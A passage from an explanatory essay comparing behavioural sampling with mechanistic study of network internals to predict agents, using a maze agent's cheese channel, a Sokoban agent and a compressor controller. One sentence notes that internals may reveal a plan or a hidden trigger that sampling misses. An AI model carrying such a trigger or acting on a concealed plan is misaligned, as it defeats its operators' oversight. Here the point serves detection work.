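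If Cammarata is right, finding meaningful parts will take much less work, but that would not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour. The cheese channels were easy to interpret, yet the agent's choice at the fork remained unexplained because it depends on how the parts interact. In the Sokoban study, researchers explained more by following the weights from one channel to the next.

### Using samples to decide what to look for inside

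Sampling has the better record so far for an operator who needs to anticipate an agent. Its predictions concern behaviour the operator can observe, testers can measure their accuracy on new cases, and the method works even when the controller's internals are inaccessible. In practice, sampling also comes before mechanistic explanation. Mini and colleagues chose their network because its behaviour in test mazes had already shown that something was wrong. Without that evidence, they would have had little reason to look for separate signals for the cheese and the corner.

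Studying an agent's internals is most useful when several explanations fit its past behaviour but predict different actions later. A Sokoban agent that compares path lengths and one that keeps the first path to connect would behave alike in most levels. Sampling could distinguish them only if the tester thought of a level where they act differently, whereas studying the weights shows which process the network uses. Studying the internals may also reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, or signs of a hidden trigger that no practical sample would set off.

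The maze agent shows how sampling and mechanistic explanation can work together. According to the regression, cheese far from the corner attracts the agent less. One possible reason is that the network registers this cheese more weakly. Another is that it registers all cheese equally well, but later layers give less weight to cheese far from the corner. Both would produce the same choices, so more runs would not show which is correct.

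In the redirection experiment, the team put the same value of +5.5 into channel 55 wherever the target was, but the agent still responded less to targets far from its usual path to the corner. A weaker signal in that channel therefore can't be the whole reason that remote targets affect the agent less, and later layers probably play a part. Remote targets also require the agent to leave its usual path for longer, so a better test would compare only the first turn at the fork.

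The same approach would work for the version of the compressor controller that leaves the second compressor off for ten minutes after a sudden drop in pressure. Sampling whole histories reveals the pattern and suggests that the network stores information about the drop. A researcher with internal access could then look for a memory value that changes when the pressure drops and returns to normal ten minutes later. If resetting that value during the ten minutes makes the compressor start, the value helps to cause the delay. The operator's display could show when the value is active. The tester would still have to check, on new rollouts, how often the compressor stays off when the display shows that it should.
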